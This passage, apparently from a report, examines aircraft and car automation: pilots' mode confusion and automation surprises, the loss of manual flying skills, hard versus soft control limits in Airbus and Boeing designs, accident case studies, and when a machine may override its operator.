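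Of 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline who were sent a questionnaire, 135 replied. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these figures may not represent the whole airline. The incidents the pilots described are more informative.

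Many of these incidents involved vertical navigation, a mode in which the computer calculates and flies the climb or descent. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated. One crew levelled off at 29,000 feet on a controller's instructions but left the planned cruise altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer. The aircraft later flew past the point where it should have started its descent, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to regain the path, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum speed.

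Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. Typically, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that the aircraft could not maintain at a safe speed. The autopilot then switched to a mode that protected the speed, and the rate changed sharply.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the standard tasks, but late in the course they still had trouble with unusual situations. For example, a pilot might correctly describe how the autothrottle behaved during a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge to a take-off that went wrong.

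In the experiment, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience in highly automated cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built in tasks and questions based on problems they had already found.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine work, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern | Fewer than 6 had difficulty |
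| Explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main autothrottle messages during take-off | 5 predicted both |
| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Explain how to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

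The take-off error could be serious because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. A similar movement of one lever sent the Air France 747 off the runway at Tahiti.

The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, which made the pointer for that signal disappear from the main display. People are poor at noticing that something has gone missing, and some pilots took several minutes to realize the pointer was gone, even though they were looking at the display.

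These results do not show how often airline pilots make mistakes, because Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to expose weak points. Some of the tests also relied on what pilots said they would do. Two said they would have held the thrust levers back by hand, which might have worked. But the experiment revealed gaps in pilots' knowledge that a survey could miss, and one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

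Experience helped with some problems. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped less with rare events, which pilots may never meet in ordinary flying.

### The A320, and where pilots look

The 737-300 had an early form of automated cockpit, and newer designs might not have shared its problems. Sarter and Woods went on to study the Airbus A320, whose automation could do more without instructions. In a survey published in 1997, they asked pilots to describe surprises and how they monitored the automation. They later observed A320 pilots on full simulated flights. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, but the pilots' difficulties had shifted from giving the wrong command towards failing to step in when the automation did something unwanted.

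A pilot has to notice a mode change before stepping in. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had come on, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the display but did not work out how the new mode would affect the aircraft.

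This helps explain how three pilots at San Francisco could miss the word HOLD on a small display in front of them. It also suggests that a larger or brighter label would solve only part of the problem, because a pilot who reads HOLD must also know that the autothrottle will no longer keep the aircraft from flying too slowly.

### How the causes reinforce one another

The conditions that Woods and Sarter linked to surprises (uncommanded changes, incomplete understanding and weak feedback) make one another worse. Pilots keep to a few reliable methods, so they rarely encounter situations in which their understanding is wrong. When they do, a vague display may not show them why the aircraft behaved as it did, so they may not correct their misunderstanding.

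Sherry, Feary and colleagues gave a clear example of weak feedback in *Autopilot Tutor*. On the autopilot they studied, the same mode message could appear whether the aircraft was going to level off at the assigned altitude or fly away from it. The vertical-speed wheel was also ambiguous. Turning it normally made the aircraft climb or descend to the selected altitude at the chosen rate, but if the autopilot had already begun to level off, turning it cancelled the level-off. The panel did not show which would happen, so pilots had to remember the rule.

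Training could fill such gaps, but training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that needed more training time than the airlines could provide. Some airlines taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on ordinary flights. When Mauro and colleagues asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour, between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct answer, depending on the case.

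In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 automation surprises that airline crews reported to a confidential American safety database in 2012. In 64 per cent of them, the aircraft's speed, course or height had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half happened during arrival and approach, when pilots are busy and controllers often change their instructions.

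Trippe and Mauro could identify what had set off the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots' mistakes in using the automation accounted for 140 of these (66 per cent), but in 73 of the 140 the pilots had been trying to follow a late change of route from air traffic control. The automation or another aircraft system appeared to be responsible in 24 per cent of the cases, though the reports seldom included the results of a mechanic's inspection.

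### Searching a design for mode confusion

Researchers have also looked for mode confusion before a pilot reports it. They describe a machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and describe the operator's beliefs about the machine in the same way. A computer can then check every possible sequence of events and list the situations in which the operator's belief does not match the machine's state.

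*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives an example involving a car's cruise control. Degani had set it to 40 miles an hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that cruise control was on. He took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40, the cruise control started to drive the car again, and he lost control as the car entered an intersection, which was luckily empty.

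A simplified cruise control has three states: manual, holding the set speed, and overridden by the accelerator. Suppose the driver's mental model includes only the first two, and the driver believes pressing the accelerator turns cruise control off, as pressing the brake does.

| Event | Machine | Driver's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | Manual |
| Driver sets the speed at 40 | Holding 40 | Holding 40 |
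| Driver accelerates to 60 | Overridden, with 40 still stored | Manual |
| Driver lifts off and the car slows to 40 | Holding 40 | Manual |

Three machine states and two beliefs make six possible pairs. If we apply every event (setting a speed, accelerating, slowing to the set speed and braking) to each pair in turn, only the four pairs in the table occur. The last is the dangerous one, because the car is controlling its speed while the driver believes it isn't. The mistake begins one step earlier, when the driver accelerates, but has no effect until the car slows down. Degani drove for ten miles in that condition.

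The search also points to possible repairs. One is to make pressing the accelerator cancel cruise control, as the driver believes it does, but drivers who wanted it to resume after overtaking would then have to set it again. Another is to let it resume and add a light showing that it is still engaged, which would help only if the driver looked at it. Andre and Degani pointed out that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls of Degani's car whether cruise control would resume. The switches were in the same position either way, so the driver had to remember what had happened earlier.

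The computer scientist John Rushby applied this kind of search to aircraft and reproduced a real conflict between an MD-88 airliner's autopilot and its crew. The method is limited because the researcher has to decide what the pilot wrongly believes, and the search may miss the real mistake if that guess is wrong.

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, assume that the pilot knows the autopilot's rules but may miss a mode change. Their model uses two markers, called tokens, one for the autopilot's state and one for the pilot's belief about it. When the pilot selects a mode, both tokens move. When the autopilot changes mode without the pilot noticing, only its own token moves, and any later step that needs both tokens in the same place is blocked. A program can search the model for these blocked steps.

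They designed an autopilot based on several real ones, found three such conflicts in it and tested them on ten light-aircraft pilots in a simulator. A pilot resolved a conflict by keeping the aircraft within set height limits.

| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid overspeeding, after an instruction to level off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
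| Disconnected as the aircraft neared its target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The pilots had practised all three situations less than two hours earlier and had explained the autopilot's logic correctly. The climb surprised most of them at a busy moment just after take-off, with another aircraft 600 feet above. In the third case, all but one thought the autopilot had broken down.

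The experiment shows why designers need both methods. The search treated the three conflicts alike, but the pilots handled one much better than the others. Pizziol and colleagues also warned that the search might not find every conflict. Their volunteers had less experience with automation than airline pilots, and all encountered the conflicts in the same order, so the results may overstate the risk in an airliner.

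### Long monitoring and lost skills

A pilot who notices a problem may still have trouble taking over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, including the rare failures that the machine cannot handle. Operators need practice to deal with these failures, but automation takes away most of that practice. She also doubted that anyone could watch closely for long while almost nothing happened.

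Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Volunteers chose routes in a car-navigation task with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to make decisions by themselves. Those who had shared the decisions with the computer were less affected. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was switching from working on a problem to passively accepting an answer. The experiment was too short for volunteers to lose a skill, so it demonstrated a different problem from the skill loss that worries many pilots.

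AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reported that 80 per cent of 151 respondents to a survey by Europe's aviation regulator thought basic manual and mental flying skills declined without practice. In an airline survey described by the Flight Safety Foundation, a third of 105 responses about automation mentioned the loss of traditional flying skills.

In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues measured the decline directly by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a moving map, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their thoughts wander while the automation was flying did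 worse at these mental tasks.

This finding only partly supports the pilots' fears, because it suggests that pilots retain hand-flying skills better than the mental skills of flying. An airline that responds by having pilots fly more approaches by hand, with the map and the flight director still on, may be training the skill that least needs practice. But a simulator study of 16 pilots cannot show how well hand-flying skills last over a whole career, or how well pilots would fly by hand in an aircraft that is out of trim with many alarms sounding.

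### Emergencies that pilots expect

Airlines train pilots for emergencies in simulators, but the pilots often know what is coming. In another study, published in 2013, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots a stall, windshear and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded quickly and consistently when the events came as they did in routine training, but more slowly and with more variation when they came unexpectedly.

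Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported a similar result in 2017. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls in a simulator, then faced one stall they expected and one they did not. They had more difficulty following the recovery steps in the unexpected stall.

Researchers distinguish surprise from startle, an automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Startle usually passes quickly. A surprised pilot has to correct a mistaken understanding of the situation, which can take much longer and is harder under stress. The Qantas captain pulled back on his stick at once when the nose dropped, but he could not have worked out from his displays which computer was reacting to which false reading.

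These experiments support the NTSB's criticism of Boeing's assumptions about the 737 MAX. A pilot who knows that a test involves the stabilizer will probably respond faster than one who has just taken off with passengers. The experiments may underestimate this difference, because volunteers in a simulator know they are safe and expect something to happen.

### How common and how serious surprises are

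In 1996 an FAA team reviewing how crews worked with automated cockpits found gaps in pilots' understanding of the automation's modes and limits, according to Sherry and colleagues. FlightGlobal's Learmount reported that the FAA did not seem able to find a single solution, and that the review described an aviation system resistant to the kind of change needed. In 2013 an FAA-industry working group found that pilots still had trouble selecting, understanding and keeping track of modes, and recommended more practice in manual flying. The Flight Safety Foundation reported Woods telling an audience that specialists had been warning since 1996 about the loss of flying skills.

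Karel Hurts and Robert de Boer thought that researchers had relied too much on laboratory studies and accidents, and surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about ordinary flights. The pilots reported about three automation surprises a year each. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases had put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed. For each pilot, that gives fewer than:

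3 × 0.1 = 0.3 a year

An individual pilot might therefore go more than three years without one, and most such events end harmlessly, which accident reports can obscure. But among 10,000 pilots, the same upper limit amounts to 3,000 reports a year, or about 1,500 flights if both pilots in a cockpit report each event.

Surveys also leave out the surprises that pilots did not notice. Most of the pilots in the experiment by Pizziol and colleagues did not know that their autopilot had climbed towards another aircraft, so they could not have reported it in a questionnaire. In Trippe and Mauro's sample, controllers noticed 63 per cent of the course deviations before the pilots did.

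De Boer and Sidney Dekker later used survey data to test the two rival explanations of automation surprises. One is that pilots trust the automation too much to check it, and the other is that surprises arise as people try to make sense of a complicated situation. The pilots' answers fitted the second explanation well.

A questionnaire is a weak test of the first explanation, because people often don't realize they weren't paying attention. The eye-tracking study had found both problems. Some pilots did not look at the mode display, and others looked without understanding it. Better monitoring would help the pilots who did not look, but those who did not understand need a display that shows what the aircraft will do next. Trippe and Mauro recommended such a display, along with better training. They also suggested changing arrival and approach procedures so that controllers give crews fewer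 instructions that are hard to program in time.

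## Override authority: hard limits, soft limits and disconnect switches

Even a pilot who knows what the automation is doing needs a way to stop it. When the pilot's commands conflict with the computer's, the aircraft's design determines which take effect. A pilot who pulls an Airbus sidestick all the way back gets only as much lift as the software allows, whereas one who pulls hard enough on the control column of a Boeing 777 can stall the aircraft.

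### Five ways to settle a conflict

| Design | What the operator must know | What the operator must do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Nothing if the limit is right, but which unit to switch off if it is wrong | Move the control as far as needed | No time if the limit is right, but almost an hour on Lufthansa 1829, where it was wrong |
| Soft limit | Whether the danger outside is worse than exceeding the limit | Use extra force | As long as the decision takes |
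| Disconnect by force | Almost nothing, except that the automation is now off | Push or pull against it | About a second |
| Disconnect by switch | That the automation is acting, and which switch stops it | Press the switch | A moment to press, but up to several minutes to identify, as with the 737 MAX's cutout switches |
| Interlock | The condition that releases the device | Meet the condition or wait | Nine seconds at Warsaw |

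Disconnecting by force suits an emergency best, because the pilot's instinctive reaction is also the correct one. But a pilot can do it by accident. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light when one of them apparently leaned on the control column, which switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and about 100 people died when the aircraft crashed in the Everglades. *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, a guide for flight crews, lists contrary pressure on the column or stick among the causes of unintended disconnections.

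A switch avoids this problem, but its position matters. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the American pilots' union ALPA, compared small airliners that have stick pushers, which push the control column forward to prevent a stall. On the Embraer 145, one button on the control yoke turned off the pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim. On the Canadair CRJ, the switch for the pusher was next to the captain's knee.

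### The case for hard limits

In normal law, Airbus software keeps the bank angle within 67 degrees, the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down, and the load between 2.5 g and −1 g. The main argument for such limits is that a frightened pilot can use all the performance they allow without having to judge where the limits are. Without them, the pilot has to find the angle of greatest lift, just short of the stall, by pulling until the stick shaker starts and then holding the nose there as the speed changes.

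In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew had started to pull up. Investigators calculated that if the pilots had held exactly the right angle, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point of impact. Rogers, who wanted pilots to have more authority, said fly-by-wire controls might have prevented the crash.

He and other test pilots compared the two designs by flying terrain-escape manoeuvres in a real Airbus A330 and a real Boeing 777. American airlines flying Airbuses were then telling pilots to raise the nose at 3 degrees a second, as in older aircraft. Airbus recommended pulling the stick fully back. In the Flight Test Safety Workshop's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022), Terry Lutz, who took part in the A330 tests and later flew for Airbus, gave the results for that aircraft:

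| Technique in the A330 | Rate at which the nose rose | Time below the starting height |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle pull | About 3 degrees a second | 7.8 seconds |
| Stick fully back | About 6 degrees a second | 5.3 seconds |

The full pull would have put the aircraft 115 feet above its starting height in the time the gentle pull took to return it to that height. The airlines did not trust the hard limit, so they had been giving up much of its benefit.

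Neither aircraft had a clear advantage in the basic manoeuvre. The 777 could raise its nose faster and pull more g, but it did not necessarily lose less height. When the pilots had to achieve a particular result, they did so sooner and more consistently in the A330. They still preferred the 777's soft limits in case they met a situation the designers had not foreseen. Rogers called this preference a subjective judgement, and the tests give it little support.

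Lutz also showed that the fatal accident rate of Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had fallen sharply by about 2010, while the rate for its older wide-body aircraft had stayed roughly level. This is weaker evidence, because newer aircraft also have better displays and terrain warnings. The 777 entered service in 1995 with soft limits, and no passenger died in a 777 crash until the one in San Francisco in 2013. The accident rates therefore support fly-by-wire control in general more than they support hard limits.

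### The case for soft limits

Rogers argued that designers who try to remove pilot error may replace it with their own. His examples included Warsaw and an A300 whose cockpit displays all went blank for a time during an upset. Airbus's engineers had made the displays reset if the roll data changed faster than 40 degrees a second, because they assumed no A300 would roll that fast. A Boeing test pilot had also told him about lightning that welded both angle-of-attack vanes in place. Under American rules the captain is the final authority on how to operate the aircraft, and Rogers thought software should not take that authority away.

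His strongest practical example concerned a dive towards the ground. Regulators require an airliner to withstand 2.5 g in normal use, with a margin of 50 per cent before the structure may fail, which gives 3.75 g. If the speed stays constant, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly:

height lost = speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ (9.8 × (load in g − 1))

An aircraft pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second loses about 360 metres of height at 2.5 g and 200 metres at 3.75 g. With 250 metres to spare, a pilot held to a hard limit of 2.5 g would avoid damaging the aircraft in the pull-out but would hit the ground, while a pilot who could exceed the limit might survive. According to Aviation Today (1999), the 777's pilot can pull 5 g if necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

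Rogers calculated that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand even more. The same total force on the wings produces a higher g when the aircraft weighs less:

(2.5 × 1.5 × 169,750 pounds) ÷ 130,000 pounds ≈ 4.9 g

An Airbus engineer told him that no analysis supported this figure. One difficulty is that an engine doesn't get lighter as fuel burns, so the structure holding it has to carry the full extra load.

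Airbus may also have had less choice than the debate suggests. Rogers cited unpublished research by Boeing and the research company Calspan indicating that increasing the force does not work well as a soft limit on a small stick that moves only a short distance. The 777 has a large column. It also has a guarded switch above the pilots that turns off the main flight computers and connects the controls directly to the surfaces. Rogers found no switch as readily available in the Airbus.

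He proposed keeping the hard limits and adding a button to remove them. The F-16 fighter had already been given a similar switch after one aircraft became stuck in a stall at a very high angle of attack during testing. Its control software did not let the pilot move the tail far enough to recover, and the pilot escaped the stall only by using a parachute fitted to the aircraft for the tests. The switch that engineers then added gave the pilot direct control of the tail. Lutz used the same example while defending hard limits, so the two men disagreed less about an emergency override than the usual contrast between Airbus and Boeing suggests. Even with an override, a pilot still has to know when the limit is wrong.

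### China Airlines 006: recovery beyond the design loads

Rogers cited China Airlines flight 006 as a case in which a crew needed or used more than 2.5 g. On 19 February 1985 the Boeing 747SP, which had conventional controls, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles with 274 people on board when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot could not move the rudder, which a pilot would normally use to counter the uneven thrust. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot turned the control wheel further left until it reached its limit of 22.9 degrees.

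The captain was concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed, and did not use the rudder either. Just over a minute after the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft was banked 64 degrees to the right. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, and the aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. After it came out of the cloud and he saw the horizon, he stabilised it at about 9,500 feet.

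The load had peaked at 4.8 g and 5.1 g, about twice the design limit. It tore large pieces off the tail and bent the wingtips permanently upwards by 2 to 3 inches. Two people suffered serious injuries, but everyone survived.

The flight shows that an airliner can survive loads well above its design limit, but not that the crew needed such loads to recover. The loads peaked at about 30,500 and 19,100 feet, and the captain had still not regained control after either peak. Pulling back on the control column also slowed the aircraft so much that the recorder later showed between 54 and 110 knots, far below the stalling speed of about 155. An aircraft with Airbus's limits on bank and pitch would probably not have entered such a dive if it had stayed in normal law.

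The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and said he had relied too much on the autopilot. The autopilot had corrected for the growing imbalance until it reached the limit of what it could correct, which kept him from noticing the problem. A limit on g would not have helped him notice it.

### US Airways 1549: full back stick above the Hudson

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, glided it onto the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Early in the emergency he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity, and this kept the flight controls in normal law.

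In the last 150 feet, the aircraft was slow enough to activate its angle-of-attack protection. Sullenberger gradually pulled the stick back to soften the landing and held it fully back for the last 50 feet. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The angle of attack still rose from about 8 to 13 degrees, and the aircraft touched the water at about 125 knots.

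The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes both a benefit and a drawback of the A320's stall protection. It let Sullenberger pull fully back without any risk of stalling, but it could also weaken his nose-up commands. The software damps the aircraft's response to keep the nose from swinging up and down, and he had only a few seconds left for that response to build. The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet a second when it hit the river, more than three times the 3.5 feet a second that Airbus had assumed when showing that an A320 could ditch, and the impact broke open the rear fuselage.

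With a soft limit, he might have raised the nose a little further and landed more gently, but he might also have stalled 50 feet above the water. It would have been very hard to find the best angle by feel, without engines, in a manoeuvre that pilots never practise in a real aircraft.

The NTSB (2010) did not treat the protection as a mistake. It wanted Airbus pilots to learn more about how the protection works, and it wanted manufacturers to prove that pilots without exceptional skill or strength could achieve the assumed ditching conditions with no engine power.

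### Air France 447: giving control back to the pilots

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris met ice crystals that blocked its pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Without consistent readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode with no hard limit on angle of attack. Less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

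The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The investigators' early findings, in the forum post *New findings*, show that he kept making mainly nose-up inputs and that the engines responded normally throughout. The angle of attack stayed above 35 degrees. The speeds on the captain's display and the standby instrument had disagreed for less than a minute. The automatic trim followed the pilot's stick and moved the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up.

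The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Airbus's engineers had designed the system to reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, because the vanes are unreliable at such low speeds. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. The warning could therefore start when a pilot correctly pushed the stick forward and stop when the pilot pulled it back.

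The BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds. A European design rule, mentioned in a forum exchange between Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen to about the value at which the warning began.

The Air France crash is strong evidence that an aircraft does not necessarily become safe when the computer returns control to the pilot. Pulling the stick back caused the stall because the aircraft was in alternate law; in normal law the software would have prevented it even with the stick fully back. Airbus recommends full back stick for escaping terrain, so a pilot has to know which law is active before using it. Nobody has shown that the Air France pilot had that manoeuvre in mind, but confusing the two laws is clearly dangerous.

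When control returns to pilots after a loss of airspeed readings, they can usually manage by holding a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings come back. The BEA examined 13 incidents similar to Air France's, and the crews had kept control in all of them. The Air France crew had to hold pitch and thrust at night, in turbulence, without warning and with no display of the angle of attack.

Lutz considered the loss of angle-of-attack protection a fault in Airbus's design, since the angle-of-attack vanes were working. But the safe angle depends partly on Mach number, which the computers could not calculate with the probes blocked. They could have used a cautious fixed limit instead. However, the Lufthansa 1829 crew had to force their aircraft into alternate law to stop a protection that had activated falsely. If Airbus had made the protection impossible to lose, it might have saved the Air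 France flight, but it might also have left the Lufthansa pilots unable to stop their aircraft from descending into the ground.

### The American rule on overriding an autopilot

The FAA's main rule on override authority is section 25.1329 of its standards for large aircraft. *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) required "positive interlocks" to prevent autopilots and connected equipment from working together incorrectly. The 2006 revision added requirements on override, speed protection and cockpit displays, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006). A joint safety plan, *SE032*, similarly aimed to make autopilots give way when a pilot pushes or pulls hard.

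The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, sets these conditions:

- Each pilot must have a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, and one for the autothrust on the thrust levers.
- The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot applies force against it.
- Pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the autothrust is on, and doing so must not create a hazard.
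- Disconnecting the autopilot must trigger a distinct light and sound.
- The system must not steer the aircraft towards an unsafe speed.

An autopilot that trimmed against the pilot, as one did at Nagoya, could not meet the second condition. Under the rule, the manufacturer may either make the autopilot disconnect or let the pilot overpower it safely.

Section 25.1329 covers flight guidance systems, which leaves a large gap where the Airbus and Boeing disputes are concerned. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) explains that these systems include autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust. Envelope protection works even when a pilot is flying by hand, and nothing in the section gives the pilot the right to override that protection. MCAS also acted during manual flight, and only when the autopilot was off.

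### Brake override and the engine switch in cars

Car designers have an easier choice, because stopping is usually safe. Most drivers would brake if the accelerator stuck, and a brake override cuts the engine's power when they do. In the 2009 San Diego crash, where a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal, an override would probably have cut the power within a second or two of the driver braking.

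Drivers occasionally press both pedals on purpose, for example to start on a steep hill. Manufacturers therefore often make the override act only above a low speed, or only if the driver pressed the accelerator before the brake. Like the Camry's fuel cut, the override may fail along with the throttle if both depend on the same faulty processor. It is therefore a much better remedy for a trapped pedal than for a software failure.

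Shutting off the engine is a separate remedy, and it requires the driver to know how. A long press of the start button protects against an accidental knock, but in the three seconds that the San Diego Lexus needed, a car at 100 miles an hour, or 44.7 metres a second, travels:

44.7 × 3 ≈ 134 metres

In 2011 NHTSA proposed a standard half-second press, which would cut the distance travelled during the press to about 22 metres. A shorter press is easier to make by mistake, but a driver in a runaway car is unlikely to remember the owner's manual's instructions for a longer one. Shifting into neutral also disconnects the engine from the wheels and leaves the power steering working.

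### When a machine may act against its operator

Brake override chooses between two commands from the same driver. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, and Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the harder problem of whether a machine should act when the operator has done nothing or has done the wrong thing. In a 2012 paper, they used probability theory to argue that it sometimes should, even without the operator's permission. They questioned the common principle of automation design that the human must always have the final say.

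A simple calculation in the same spirit compares the expected harm of waiting with that of acting:

act if: chance of real danger × chance the operator fails × harm of a crash > chance of a false alarm × harm of acting needlessly

Suppose that a crash counts as 1,000 units of harm. All the other numbers in this example are also invented.

| Situation | Expected harm of waiting | Expected harm of acting |
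|---|---|---|
| Driver floors the accelerator in front of a wall | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Terrain alarm sounds on an airliner at high altitude | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.9 × 200 = 180 |

Cutting the power is much the better choice in the car, because a needless intervention delays the driver only briefly. In the aircraft, the alarm is probably false, the crew have time to check it, and an abrupt climb could be dangerous.

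Rogers had raised this second problem in 1999. Airbus was considering making the very large airliner that became the A380 pull up automatically after a terrain warning. He knew of false warnings in holding patterns, where aircraft circle above one another and a radar altimeter can pick up the aircraft below instead of the ground. An automatic climb could then take the aircraft into the path of another. The pilots might also mistake the manoeuvre for a malfunction and fight it. Rogers called it "unconscionable" to give a system that power without an override.

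Besides the chance of a false alarm, he objects that designers can estimate the risks only of situations they have thought of. The Qantas and Lufthansa pitch-downs came from combinations of failures that Airbus had missed or dismissed, so the calculation would have misrepresented their probability. It also seems unfair to let a machine overrule the pilot or driver if the law holds them responsible for the outcome. People who expect the machine to save them may also pay less attention.

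There are good reasons to be cautious about letting machines override their operators, but people can also die when a machine waits for a mistaken operator. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with software that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits the software with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. It acts only at almost the last moment, by which time a pilot in control would normally have pulled up, and the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre. An airliner rolls and climbs much more slowly, so a similar system would have to act earlier, when it is harder to tell a real emergency from a false alarm.
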